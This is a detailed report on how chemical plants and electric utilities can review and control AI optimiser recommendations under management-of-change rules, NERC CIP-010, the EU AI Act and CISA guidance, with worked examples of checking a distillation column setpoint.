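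Staff at the CONDEA Vista plant in Baltimore did consult experts when a reactor became plugged with sludge, about three months after the plant changed its catalyst process. A chemist tested a sample and found that it reacted with water, giving off heat and gas. He and an engineer still recommended adding water, because they thought a large amount added quickly would absorb the heat. But gas could not escape from the reactor as freely as it had in the laboratory test, and the temperature sensor they relied on was in a stagnant pipe.

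After the two had gone home, supervisors agreed by telephone to add a short burst of steam. The night shift took the one-line written instruction to mean continuous steam. The reactor exploded, injuring four people and causing an estimated $13 million in damage. The CSB says an approval step might have brought in a technical manager who could have seen the flaws in the plan.

Neither the Equilon nor the CONDEA Vista team faced an emergency that required a fast decision. The CSB therefore recommends well-defined limits in the procedures for all common tasks, so that people on shift can recognise when to stop and call for a review. That advice also suits a plant where software proposes changes. An operator can refer a recommendation to an engineer simply because it falls outside the documented limits, without having to prove that it is wrong.

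### Five proposals for one reactor

These rules settle some AI proposals easily and leave others open. Suppose the reactor with the 160 to 172 °C operating range is running at 165 °C. Its feed rate is 100 tonnes an hour, and the operating limit on feed is 108. An advisory system makes three recommendations, and its supplier suggests two further changes:

- Raise the temperature to 166 °C to suit the current feed.
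- Run at 183 °C for two days to clear a backlog of orders.
- Raise the feed rate by 0.5% a week for 20 weeks.
- Replace the optimiser's model with one retrained on the past year's data.
- Let the optimiser write the temperature setpoint itself.

The operator can accept 166 °C without an MOC review and record it in the shift log, as long as the plant is in the condition for which engineers set the range. If equipment is out for maintenance, the operator should ask before moving towards the upper end of the range.

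Running at 183 °C would exceed the safe limit as well as the operating range, so the proposal needs a full review. The operator should not have an approve button for it. The short duration doesn't exempt it. OSHA warns in Appendix C that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and asks employers to set a time limit and make sure the process returns to its original condition. The reviewers would have to redo the assessment that produced the 180 °C limit. If nobody on site can explain why the limit is 180 °C, the site should refuse the proposal until someone can.

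The weekly feed increases are harder to classify, because each one looks like routine adjustment. Increases of 0.5% a week would compound to raise the feed rate from 100 to about 110.5 tonnes an hour after 20 weeks. The 16th increase would take the rate past the limit of 108, and a check against that limit would catch it. A check that compares each proposal only with the previous week's setting would never show a change of more than 0.5%.

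If the operating limit were 115, all 20 increases would stay within it, and nothing in OSHA's rule would clearly require a review. But the plant would be running 10% harder than when engineers last considered its fouling, wear and relief capacity. OSHA requires employers to certify every year that the operating procedures are current, and to update the hazard analysis at least every five years. Either might reveal the drift, but possibly long after it happened.

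A site can close this gap by measuring every proposal against the value at the last formal review and capping the total change. With a cap of 5%, the tenth weekly increase would trigger a review, because it would bring the total to about 5.1%. The cap is an engineering judgement that depends on the equipment. The reference value should change only when reviewers approve a new one in a formal review; otherwise each accepted recommendation would reset the total to zero.

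OSHA lists computer program revisions among equipment changes in Appendix C, which is a good reason to send a retrained model through management of change (MOC), even though retraining changes no valve or setpoint. A supplier could argue that an advisory model controls no equipment, or that the retrained version is a replacement in kind because it has the same inputs, outputs and accuracy.

The second argument depends on what the specification contains. A specification that covers only accuracy is too weak, because an accurate model can still recommend poor setpoints, as Dake and colleagues found. A better specification covers the recommendations. Engineers can run the old and new models on, say, 200 past operating conditions and examine every case where the recommendations differ by more than a set amount. The argument that an advisory model controls nothing is also weak if operators follow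 its advice, as they did at Borouge.

Some systems, including Borouge's, re-estimate part of their model at every run. A team couldn't review each new estimate, but it can review the updating method once and set a range for the estimates. The software can then stop giving advice when an estimate falls outside that range.

Although OSHA's rule does not mention operating modes, switching from advisory mode to closed loop is a reason to use MOC because it changes the control software, the operating procedures and the training operators need. This is true even if every setpoint would be the same in both modes. If the site also plans to employ fewer operators on the process, OSHA's directive makes the staffing cut a change that needs its own assessment.

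A formal request at least prompts someone to decide. Management of change (MOC) starts when a person recognises a change, so it will not by itself detect an AI system gradually becoming autonomous in practice, because nobody files a request for that.

### Model updates that escape change control

A supplier can also change the advice without the site doing anything. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article by Keirsten Brager of the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes changes that may not go through an electric utility's change process. For example, a vendor may activate an extra function in software that passed the utility's review two years before, staff may link an approved tool to another source of data, or an updated model may give operators different recommendations.

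In North America, the relevant rule for grids is CIP-010, a mandatory cybersecurity standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It applies to the computer systems that matter most to the high-voltage grid. Under CIP-010-4, the version now in force, a utility records a baseline of these systems' operating systems or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. The utility must authorise and document any departure from the baseline, and update the baseline within 30 days of completing the change.

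Suppose a dispatcher uses a tool that ranks switching actions with a model on the vendor's servers, and the vendor replaces that model overnight. The next morning the tool may recommend opening a different line. The utility's baseline shows no change, because the software version, ports and patches on the utility's computer are the same.

NERC has rewritten the standard, but the new text doesn't close this gap. The marked-up draft of *CIP-010-5* (2024) strikes out the baseline items. The approved *CIP-010-5* instead requires utilities to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of cyber security controls, such as network access rules, protection against malicious code and login methods. Each utility defines which changes those are. The examples include software updates, so installing a new model on a protected computer could well require authorisation. But a new model on a vendor's server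 would not require it if every security control stayed the same, even if the model gave very different advice.

The new version sensibly goes beyond a baseline-only approach, because virtual machines no longer stay on particular servers. FERC, the US energy regulator, accepted this reasoning from NERC in its order approving the new version, *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). The revised standards take effect on 1 July 2028, with earlier adoption allowed, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). Ontario's grid operator, IESO, lists the same date in *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026). Johnson's *2025-06 Project Update* (2026) shows that NERC was already drafting a further version in May 2026.

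CIP-010 is a cybersecurity standard, and a utility can comply with it fully while the advice its dispatchers receive gets worse. Brager recommends starting with an inventory of AI tools that shows what each one connects to and how people use its output. The utility can then decide which changes to models, prompts, data sources and vendor features need testing and approval. Brager's firm advises utilities on these standards. The recent incidents she cites all happened outside the sector, so the article identifies a plausible gap but doesn't show how often it causes trouble.

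A utility or plant can close much of the gap through its contract with the vendor. The contract can require notice before any model update and let the customer keep the old version until it has compared both versions on past cases. Each recommendation should also be labeled with the model version that produced it. Otherwise, an engineer investigating a bad recommendation may test the wrong version.

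### Whether formal review would swamp the plant

Engineers might object that MOC was designed for new pumps and pipework and could not handle the volume of AI advice. An optimiser that runs every one to five minutes, as Borouge's can, could produce between 288 and 1,440 sets of setpoints a day. No site could convene operations, maintenance and safety staff to review each one, and reviewers at a site that tried would soon be signing forms without reading them.

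OSHA leaves adjustments within the documented limits to the operator, and the review effort for other changes depends on their risk. Under Appendix C, a checklist may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, provided an authorised person reviews it and the people affected know about the change. A complex change may need a hazard evaluation and approval from several departments. The CSB similarly recommends matching the depth of analysis and the level of authority to the hazard.

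The objection still has some force. If a system made 300 recommendations a day and 1% of them fell outside the operating limits, the site would face about 1,100 formal reviews a year. The software should therefore keep its routine search inside those limits, and engineers should review related proposals together. For example, if a 172 °C limit repeatedly stops the optimiser from choosing 174 °C, they can examine once whether the limit could safely be raised.

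A site under pressure to reduce its management of change (MOC) workload may be tempted to raise an operating limit too readily. If the limit went from 172 to 176 °C, recommendations in that range would no longer need a formal review and would reach the operator as routine adjustments. The decision to raise the limit therefore needs a more thorough review than any individual setpoint it would allow.

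## Naming the responsible reviewer under the rules on human oversight

OSHA lets each employer decide who authorises a change. Rules on AI oversight describe that person in more detail, including what they must understand and be able to do. The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose.

The Act divides most duties between the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) and the deployer (the company that uses it). If a chemical site buys an optimiser, the vendor is the provider and the site is the deployer. The human oversight duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

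### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 sets design requirements for providers of high-risk systems. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

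Advisory software is easy to stop, but stopping it may not be enough, because the plant keeps running at the setpoints that operators have already accepted. If those setpoints are the problem, someone has to know which earlier values to restore.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without weighing other information properly. It is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and the article mentions systems that give recommendations in particular. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. It also examines how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. For example, a vendor could put a warning in the manual, but an operator who had read it would still be running three units and approving changes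 with the same button.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. "Natural persons" means human beings, so a site cannot assign the role to a department. The article does not explicitly require a site to record the reviewer's name, but the site would struggle to prove the competence of someone it had not identified.

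The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that companies often treat an organisational chart as enough proof that they have assigned oversight, and lists this among the gaps in deployers' evidence. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not who was at the console at a given time or whether that person could refuse a recommendation.

Article 26 also gives the deployer duties that no individual reviewer could carry out alone. The company must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

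The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems. One reviewer is therefore enough under the Act for an industrial change, though a site may still want a second person to approve changes that are hard to reverse.

### Why a grid tool and a chemical plant adviser may differ

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain two ways an AI system can become high-risk. One is for its use to be listed in Annex III of the AI Act. That list includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not include chemical production.

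An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or a product itself, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. Those laws cover pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, so some AI in a chemical plant could be high-risk this way.

Both routes depend on the term "safety component", which the EU redefined in July 2026. The official text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A safety component is now a component that is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation do not qualify if those purposes are unrelated to safety and a failure would not endanger health and safety.

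A tool that helps a grid operator decide when to disconnect customers to prevent a wider blackout could well be high-risk, because it supports a protective function in electricity supply. By contrast, a tool that advises a chemical plant on saving steam is meant to cut costs, and its sector is not in Annex III. The law firm DLA Piper draws a similar contrast between AI that optimises industrial energy use, where a failure may only reduce efficiency, and AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown.

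If a bad recommendation from the steam adviser could over-pressurise a reactor, the adviser might meet the definition of a safety component. It would be high-risk only if it also came under Annex I or Annex III, and an optimiser for a whole chemical process may come under neither. In that case, the site would have no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent reviewer, but the law on major hazards and management of change would still apply.

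The boundary is also unclear within the power sector. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that, under the draft guidelines, a system is high-risk as critical infrastructure only if the company using it is designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same grid tool could therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another.

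The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples that are hard to tell apart. An AI system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown. It is not high-risk if it detects them for a human operator to check, because it then only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". A system that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk either. The Commission reasons that a false warning does not itself create an outage, but it does not consider that an operator may switch loads in response to the warning.

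In these examples, human checking is a reason for leniency. But according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, classification under the same guidelines depends on a system's intended purpose, and human involvement does not keep a system out of the high-risk class. This reading is safer because if a utility relied on a dispatcher's checks to justify a lower classification, and the dispatcher began approving everything, the justification would no longer hold but the paperwork would stay the same.

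The examples are provisional. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state in their introduction that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Dates as they stand in December 2026

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had by then published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The main dates for industrial sites are:

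- 2 February 2025: the start of the duty to support staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 amendments softened its wording, but it already applies to every provider and deployer, including those whose systems are not high-risk.
- 2 December 2027: the start of the high-risk duties for uses in Annex III, including grid safety components.
- 2 August 2028: the start of the high-risk duties for products under Annex I.
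- 2 August 2030: the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older systems.

Other high-risk systems already in service on the relevant start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private utility that installs a grid tool in mid-2027 could therefore still use it in 2035 without these duties. The amendments do not specify whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change. A site that already sends retrained models through management of change could add that question to its form.

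Under the amendments, Articles 14 and 26 no longer apply directly to factory machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent design requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect Article 14, but the amendments do not list Article 26 among the provisions to carry over. A robot's manufacturer would therefore have to make human oversight possible, while the factory using the robot might have no matching duty to assign a competent overseer.

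### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies published voluntary guidance on operational technology that covers grids, chemical plants and factories. The agencies state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. They advise sites to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

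CISA and its partners recommend that any process using AI be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Sites should set performance and safety thresholds for switching, and their incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. This fallback only works if operators can still run the unit without AI, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills they need to do so.

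The agencies also warn of drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as the plant changes. They recommend logging the model's inputs and outputs, setting safe operating bounds and checking its performance continuously. Operators should learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

The guidance calls for commitment from senior leaders and clear roles for everyone who develops, operates or maintains the system. One stated aim is to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident. Vendors should tell customers if they find signs that their AI can give improper advice, and contracts should let the customer control when AI features are on or off.

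The guidance is more practical than the AI Act about equipment but less specific about the reviewer. It recommends that people make the decisions because they supply context and help catch errors, but it does not say how many recommendations one person can properly assess in a shift.

### What a site has to assign

Taken together, the Act and the guidance imply five things that a site should provide before it relies on a reviewer:

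- A named person: the shift roster shows who decides on the adviser's recommendations and who takes over during a break or an emergency. It also shows which engineer handles the proposals that the operator may not approve.
- Competence: the reviewer understands both the process and the ways the adviser can fail. A supervisor can check this by showing the reviewer past bad recommendations and asking what is wrong with them.
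- Time: the workload leaves room to assess each recommendation. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions time, although the "necessary support" in Article 26 could include it.
- Information: the screen shows the present and proposed values, the nearest limit and the measurements behind the recommendation, with an independent reading where one exists.
- Authority: the reviewer can refuse a recommendation or switch off the adviser without asking permission. Refusing should take no more effort than accepting.

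Time is the easiest of these to calculate. An optimiser that makes a recommendation every five minutes makes 144 in a 12-hour shift. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 7.2 hours, or 60% of the shift. Even a competent operator could not do that while also answering alarms and coordinating rounds. The site would have to reduce the number of recommendations, add staff or acknowledge that some recommendations are not reviewed.

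A manager should also be responsible for each of these conditions, because the reviewer usually cannot change them. A console operator, for example, does not write the roster, design the screen or decide how often technicians calibrate the sensors.

### Blame without control

Critics argue that naming a reviewer can make accountability worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, even if they had little control, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

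One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water. Many accounts blamed operator error, although the operators had acted on a misleading display.

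In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies require. He argues that the promise of oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. His evidence comes mainly from government decisions about individuals, so it applies only indirectly to trained process operators, who can often check a recommendation against physical measurements.

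The law can place the duties on the organisation, and Article 26 largely does. The deployer must ensure that reviewers have the necessary competence, authority and support, and it faces the Act's fines if it fails to. This answers much of Elish's criticism, although an employer may still discipline the operator and national law may still hold an individual liable.

Supporting the reviewer is a weaker answer to Green, because even a well-supported reviewer may miss errors. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then to submit that evidence to public review. A plant could apply the first part by testing its reviewers before counting their approval as a safeguard.

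### A bad recommendation on the night shift

Suppose an operator is alone at the console at 3 a.m., running three units. An AI optimiser recommends cutting the cooling water to a distillation column's condenser by 15% to save pumping power. The temperature sensor on the water supply has drifted and reads 4 °C too low, so the optimiser overestimates how much heat the water can remove. The operator is dealing with an alarm on another unit and approves the change after eight seconds. The column's pressure rises until a relief valve opens. Nobody is hurt, but the site loses six hours of production.

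The screen showed only the proposed flow and the predicted saving. The sensor was overdue for calibration, and no engineer was on call. Accepting a recommendation took one click, but rejecting one required a written explanation to the day manager.

An investigator could accurately record that the operator failed to verify the recommendation. But the operator had no practical way to verify it, so this would be the outcome Elish warns about. The site might retrain the operator and leave the sensor, screen and workload unchanged. Green's criticism would also apply if managers had accepted an adviser with poorly maintained sensors because a person would approve every change.

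Placing duties on the organisation leads to a better investigation. The site controlled the faulty input data, the staffing and the information on the screen, and it made refusing a change harder than accepting one. The investigator can also check how long other operators take to approve changes. If most take about eight seconds, such quick approval was normal at the site, and another operator would probably have made the same decision.

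But Article 26 would probably not require these duties, even after 2027, because an AI tool that suggests cost-saving changes to a chemical plant's column is unlikely to count as high-risk. The site would have to write the duties into its own procedures. A designated utility using a high-risk grid tool would be legally required to meet them, unless the tool was old enough to be exempt.

The operator would bear a larger share of the responsibility if the screen had shown a second thermometer reading 4 °C higher and the procedure had required operators to reject the advice when the two differed by more than 2 °C. This assumes that the operator had also trained on that fault, had only ten recommendations to review that night and could have called an engineer. Approving without looking would then be a failure by someone who had real control.

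Even then, the site would have to explain why the advisory software made the recommendation when the two thermometers disagreed. The software should have withheld it, because software can compare two readings more reliably than a tired operator can.

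## Checking a recommended setpoint in a chemical plant

An operator with the time, information and authority to review a recommendation also needs a method for reviewing it. The sequence below starts with checks that can quickly rule a recommendation out. Checking the size of the setpoint change comes later, because fine-tuning it is pointless if the recommendation relies on a broken instrument.

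In this invented example, a distillation column removes a light impurity from a solvent. Steam heats the reboiler at the bottom of the column and boils off the impurity. The purified solvent also leaves from the bottom, where an online analyser reads 410 parts per million (ppm) of impurity. The product limit is 500 ppm. An AI adviser proposes cutting the steam flow from 12.0 to 11.3 tonnes an hour (t/h) and predicts that the impurity will settle at 480 ppm. Its prediction errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 15 ppm. Both steam flows are within the documented limits, so the operator can decide without a formal change review.

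### Confirm that the model knows this state

The prediction of 480 ppm assumes that the column has settled. Suppose someone switched the feed to another tank 20 minutes ago, and the new feed contains more of the impurity. The analyser still reads close to 410 ppm, but the impurity will reach 440 even if nobody changes the steam. The proposed cut would add another 70 ppm and take the product to 510.

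Software can test whether a process is steady, but Dake and colleagues say the usual detection methods are fragile and need careful tuning. The screen should therefore show the last few hours of feed rate, feed composition, column temperature and impurity, along with the range of conditions in the model's data.

The operator also has to check whether the steam controller is in automatic. In manual, a new setpoint has no effect on the valve, but it may take effect unexpectedly when someone switches the controller back to automatic. In the simulated plant that Vyas and Mercangöz built, rule-based checks require evidence that the loop is in automatic and that its measurement has been verified. They also block all setpoint changes after a plant trip.

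### Check the instruments behind the advice

A wrong reading can look normal for hours. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation column while restarting it. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The column was 170 feet (52 m) tall, but its level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the displayed level with the level that investigators later calculated:

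| Time | Displayed level | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.65 ft) | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 ft) | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8.0 ft) | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 ft) | 158 ft |

The board operator expected the level to drop as the column heated up, so the falling reading looked right to him. A separate high-level alarm had failed, and he took its silence as confirmation. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been unreadable for several years because of dark residue. Operators had reported the faulty transmitter, and supervisors had put off the repair until after the start-up. In its preliminary findings, the CSB said the column should not have been started up with these known faults.

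Two other instruments contradicted the level reading. At 10:10 a.m. they showed about 20,000 barrels a day entering the column and 4,100 leaving, a net gain of about 660 barrels an hour, which made a steadily falling level implausible. The CSB concluded that probably nothing was leaving, so even the outflow reading was probably false. The flows were on separate screens, the control system did not calculate a balance, and the start-up procedure did not require one.

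An AI adviser using the Texas City transmitter would have received the same false level reading. For the invented column, the screen should therefore show the analyser reading beside evidence that does not depend on the analyser, such as the latest laboratory result and a temperature part-way up the column. In this example, the last laboratory result is nine days old and was 10 ppm higher than the analyser's reading at the time. If the analyser still reads 10 ppm low, the present impurity is 420 ppm, and the proposed cut would raise it to 490 ppm rather than the 480 ppm an operator would expect from the analyser alone.

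### Compare the prediction with the limits and with experience

The chance that the product will miss its specification depends on how many standard deviations separate the expected impurity from the limit:

P(off-specification) = 1 − Φ((L − μ) / σ)

Here L is the limit, μ is the expected impurity, σ is the standard deviation of the error, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. With μ at 480, the limit is 20/15, or 1.33, standard deviations away, and the chance of exceeding it is about 9%. With μ at 490, the limit is 0.67 standard deviations away, and the chance is about 25%. An analyser error of 2% of the limit therefore nearly triples the risk. The true risk may be higher, because an optimiser tends to select settings that its model overrates.

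The screen should show this chance and the distance to every other limit beside the predicted saving. For example, too little steam can leave too little vapour to hold the liquid on the column's trays, which an operator who looked only at the impurity would miss.

It also helps to compare the move with doing nothing. One of the validation methods that Vyas and Mercangöz tested projects both cases 30 minutes ahead. It measures the margin to each protective limit as

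m = (L − s) / (L − s₀)

where L is an upper limit, s is the projected value and s₀ is the normal value. The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. The method rejects a move that would cross a limit, or that would reduce the smallest margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing.

With 410 ppm as the normal impurity level, the proposed cut would reduce the margin from 1 to 0.22, so the method would reject it. That would be too strict for a product specification, since a cost-saving optimiser is meant to use up some of the quality margin. The rule suits pressure and other safety limits better. A 30-minute projection may also be too short. If the column's impurity completes 63% of any change in the first 40 minutes, the projection would show only about 447 ppm. *ADMITBench* sensibly has the plant's engineers set the projection length, so that the adviser cannot leave out delayed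 effects.

The operator can also check the adviser's prediction against their own expectation. Less steam should leave more impurity in the solvent and lower the temperature part-way up the column. If the adviser predicts less impurity, the operator should stop and find out why. Agreement is weaker evidence because both can be wrong, as at Texas City, where the operator's expectation matched a faulty reading.

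### Look for work in progress

A recommendation that suits the column now may be wrong an hour later. A technician may be about to take the analyser offline for calibration, so the operator would not be able to see the effect of the steam cut. The upstream unit may be about to send a different feed. The screen should list open work permits, bypassed alarms, equipment out of service and planned feed changes for the next few hours. The operator may still have to call the field crew, because people often start a job before anyone updates the list.

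Texas City shows how little of this may reach the person at the console. The night shift had filled the column and the connected pipes and heat exchangers, but the only log entry was "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with" ("raff" is raffinate, the liquid in the column). The day operator thought this meant that only the column contained liquid. The day crew also misunderstood one another about which product could go to storage, and nobody wrote the instruction down. The board operator closed the valve that would have let heavy liquid out of the column.

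### Choose the size and speed of the move

The adviser offers one value, 11.3 t/h, but the operator can choose a smaller cut. This example assumes that each 0.1 t/h of steam changes the impurity by 10 ppm, that steam costs €30 a tonne, and that reprocessing one day's off-specification product costs €5,000. The table gives the chance of missing the specification and, in brackets, the expected daily gain net of reprocessing costs.

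| New steam flow | Analyser correct | Analyser reads 10 ppm low |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 t/h | 9% (+€50) | 25% (−€760) |
| 11.4 t/h | 2.3% (+€320) | 9% (−€20) |
| 11.5 t/h | 0.4% (+€340) | 2.3% (+€250) |
| 11.6 t/h | 0.04% (+€290) | 0.4% (+€270) |

The full cut from 12.0 to 11.3 t/h would save about €500 of steam a day, but the expected loss from the risk nearly cancels that saving even if the analyser is correct. A cut to 11.5 t/h keeps five-sevenths of the saving and is worthwhile whether or not the analyser is correct. The operator can make that cut now and send a sample to the laboratory. Waiting for the result would make more sense if the only choice were between 11.3 and 12.0.

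The smallest percentages depend heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed, so nobody should take 0.04% literally. This kind of trade-off applies only to quality, so an operator should not weigh a steam saving against the chance of exceeding a safe pressure.

A sudden cut in steam can disturb the column's pressure and levels before the other controllers adjust, so the operator lowers the steam gradually over ten minutes. The screen should show several sizes of change, the risks of each, and the fastest rate that engineers allow. If it showed only the adviser's preferred value, the operator could easily treat the decision as a choice between the full cut and no cut.

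### Decide, and record the reason

The operator needs more choices than "accept" and "reject". In *ADMITBench*, valid answers also include holding the present setting, asking for verification and escalating the decision. A recommendation that fails any of the benchmark's essential checks is ineligible, however useful it would otherwise be. On that principle, a dead analyser would rule out every steam cut, but a suspected error of 10 ppm would not, because the operator can allow for it.

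Control buttons need careful design. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe a participant in a simulated control room who tried to close a display and pressed the emergency shutdown button instead. Both buttons were blue. Some participants also tried to follow the AI system's advice and the written procedure together, saw conflicts between them, and stopped using the AI. A site should tell operators in advance whether the AI's advice or the written procedure takes priority.

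When an operator rejects or changes a recommendation, the software can automatically save the proposal, the time, the model version and the readings. The operator then has to supply the reason, the evidence for it, what they did instead, and when to look again. For the column, the entry could be: "Cut to 11.5 instead of 11.3. Analyser may read 10 ppm low. Sample sent; review when result arrives." This takes less than a minute to write, and the next shift can act on it.

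An operator who rejects a recommended setpoint should record whether the reason was a wrong prediction, a doubtful instrument, bad timing or a move outside the operator's authority. An engineer would respond, respectively, by correcting the model, repairing the analyser, adding the maintenance schedule to the AI adviser's data or changing the adviser's limits. If the operator recorded only "rejected", the engineer might retrain a sound model when the fault was in the analyser.

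Rejections are harder to judge afterwards than acceptances because nobody sees what the rejected move would have done. The operator's stated reason for rejecting it is often easier to check. If the operator doubted the analyser, for example, a laboratory test can show the operator and the engineer that the analyser was correct.

Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that designers should make rejection and modification normal functions of a system. After a rejection, the software could ask the user which data or rule to change. The column's operator might enter a temporary correction of 10 ppm and ask for a new recommendation. The correction would expire when the laboratory result arrived.

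Herrmann also suggests that operators can test the AI by rejecting a recommendation. In his example, an operator who has a spare pump ready ignores a warning that the current one will fail, to see whether it does. This is reasonable only where a failure would do little harm. The chapter gives examples but no experimental evidence that such designs improve decisions.

### Watch the response and reverse it if necessary

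Before reducing the steam, the operator should know how far and how fast the impurity is expected to rise. With steam at 11.5 t/h, the impurity should settle at 460 ppm on the analyser. It should complete 63% of the rise, reaching about 442 ppm, about 40 minutes after the midpoint of the ten-minute steam reduction.

Suppose the analyser reads 455 ppm at that point. The impurity has risen by 45 ppm instead of 32, so it is heading for about 481 ppm. That is still below the limit, but the column's response is over 40% stronger than the model predicted. The operator should return the steam to 12.0 t/h and report the difference. Waiting until the analyser showed 500 ppm would be too late, because the column also takes time to recover.

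The screen should plot the measured impurity over the predicted curve and show the previous setpoint, the waiting time and the reading at which the operator should reverse the change. Amazu and colleagues found that some procedures in their experiment gave no waiting time after an action, and that participants were tempted to react again at once. Operators could face the same temptation with an optimiser that recalculates every five minutes. If they accepted another cut before the column had settled, nobody could tell which cut had caused a rise in impurity.

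If the response matches the prediction and the analyser settles at 460 ppm, the result supports the model's estimate of how the column responds to steam, but it does not show that the analyser is accurate. An analyser that always reads 10 ppm low would also follow the predicted curve while the real impurity rose from 420 to 470 ppm.

The laboratory sample therefore matters most when the operator decides whether to make the rest of the cut. Suppose the good match reduces the standard deviation of the next prediction from 15 to 8 ppm. Going from 11.5 to 11.3 t/h would save another €144 a day. If the laboratory confirms the analyser's reading, the chance of missing the specification is about 0.6%, with an expected cost of about €30, and the further cut is worthwhile. If it shows that the analyser reads 10 ppm low, the chance is about 11%, the expected cost is over €500, and the operator should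 stay at 11.5 t/h.

One sample may not be enough to show whether the analyser is accurate. If a single comparison between the laboratory and the analyser has a standard deviation of 5 ppm, an accurate analyser would still differ from the laboratory result by 10 ppm or more about one time in 20. Averaging four independent comparisons halves the standard deviation. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Validation of the Performance of Process Stream Analyzer Systems* describes a formal way to measure an analyser's precision and bias against a primary test method. The maintenance team can do this on a schedule so that operators don't have to start from a nine-day-old result.

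### What logs of operator behaviour can reveal

A control system records far more about a review than the final decision, but sites often do not use the data. At Texas City, computer records covered 19 start-ups of the column over five years. In 15 of them, operators filled the column beyond the range of the level transmitter. Only one start-up stayed within both the transmitter's range and the pressure alarm limits. Managers had access to these records, but engineers and supervisors told the CSB that they did not know about the deviations. Reviewing the logs would have shown that operators routinely departed from the procedure, and that the procedure did not address the swings in level they were trying to manage.

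In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested whether such logs can predict mistakes. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to handle three faults on a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed data from 87. Their better statistical model identified about 78% of the failures, and about 84% of its failure predictions were correct.

The number of alarms and the difficulty of the fault were the most informative measures. The number of displays a participant opened and the time they took to respond to the fault added a little information. How quickly they first switched to manual control did not help the model at all. The logs were therefore more useful for detecting when the work had become difficult than for identifying a careless operator.

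In the logs, participants with an AI assistant recovered the plant faster in the easy and moderate scenarios than those who had only on-screen procedures. In the hardest scenario, the assistant had no clear benefit. The AI group's estimated chance of success was 31% in one statistical model, against 52% for a group with prioritised alarms and paper procedures. In the other model, the AI group ranked highest, at 45%.

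The experiment covered responses to alarms, so its figures do not apply to approvals of routine advice. A site can still collect similar data, for example by recording whether the column's operator opened the analyser's history, checked the work permits, asked for a sample and checked the trend again after the move. If operators accepted 60 steam cuts in a month and opened the analyser's history before only four of them, they were probably skipping the instrument check.

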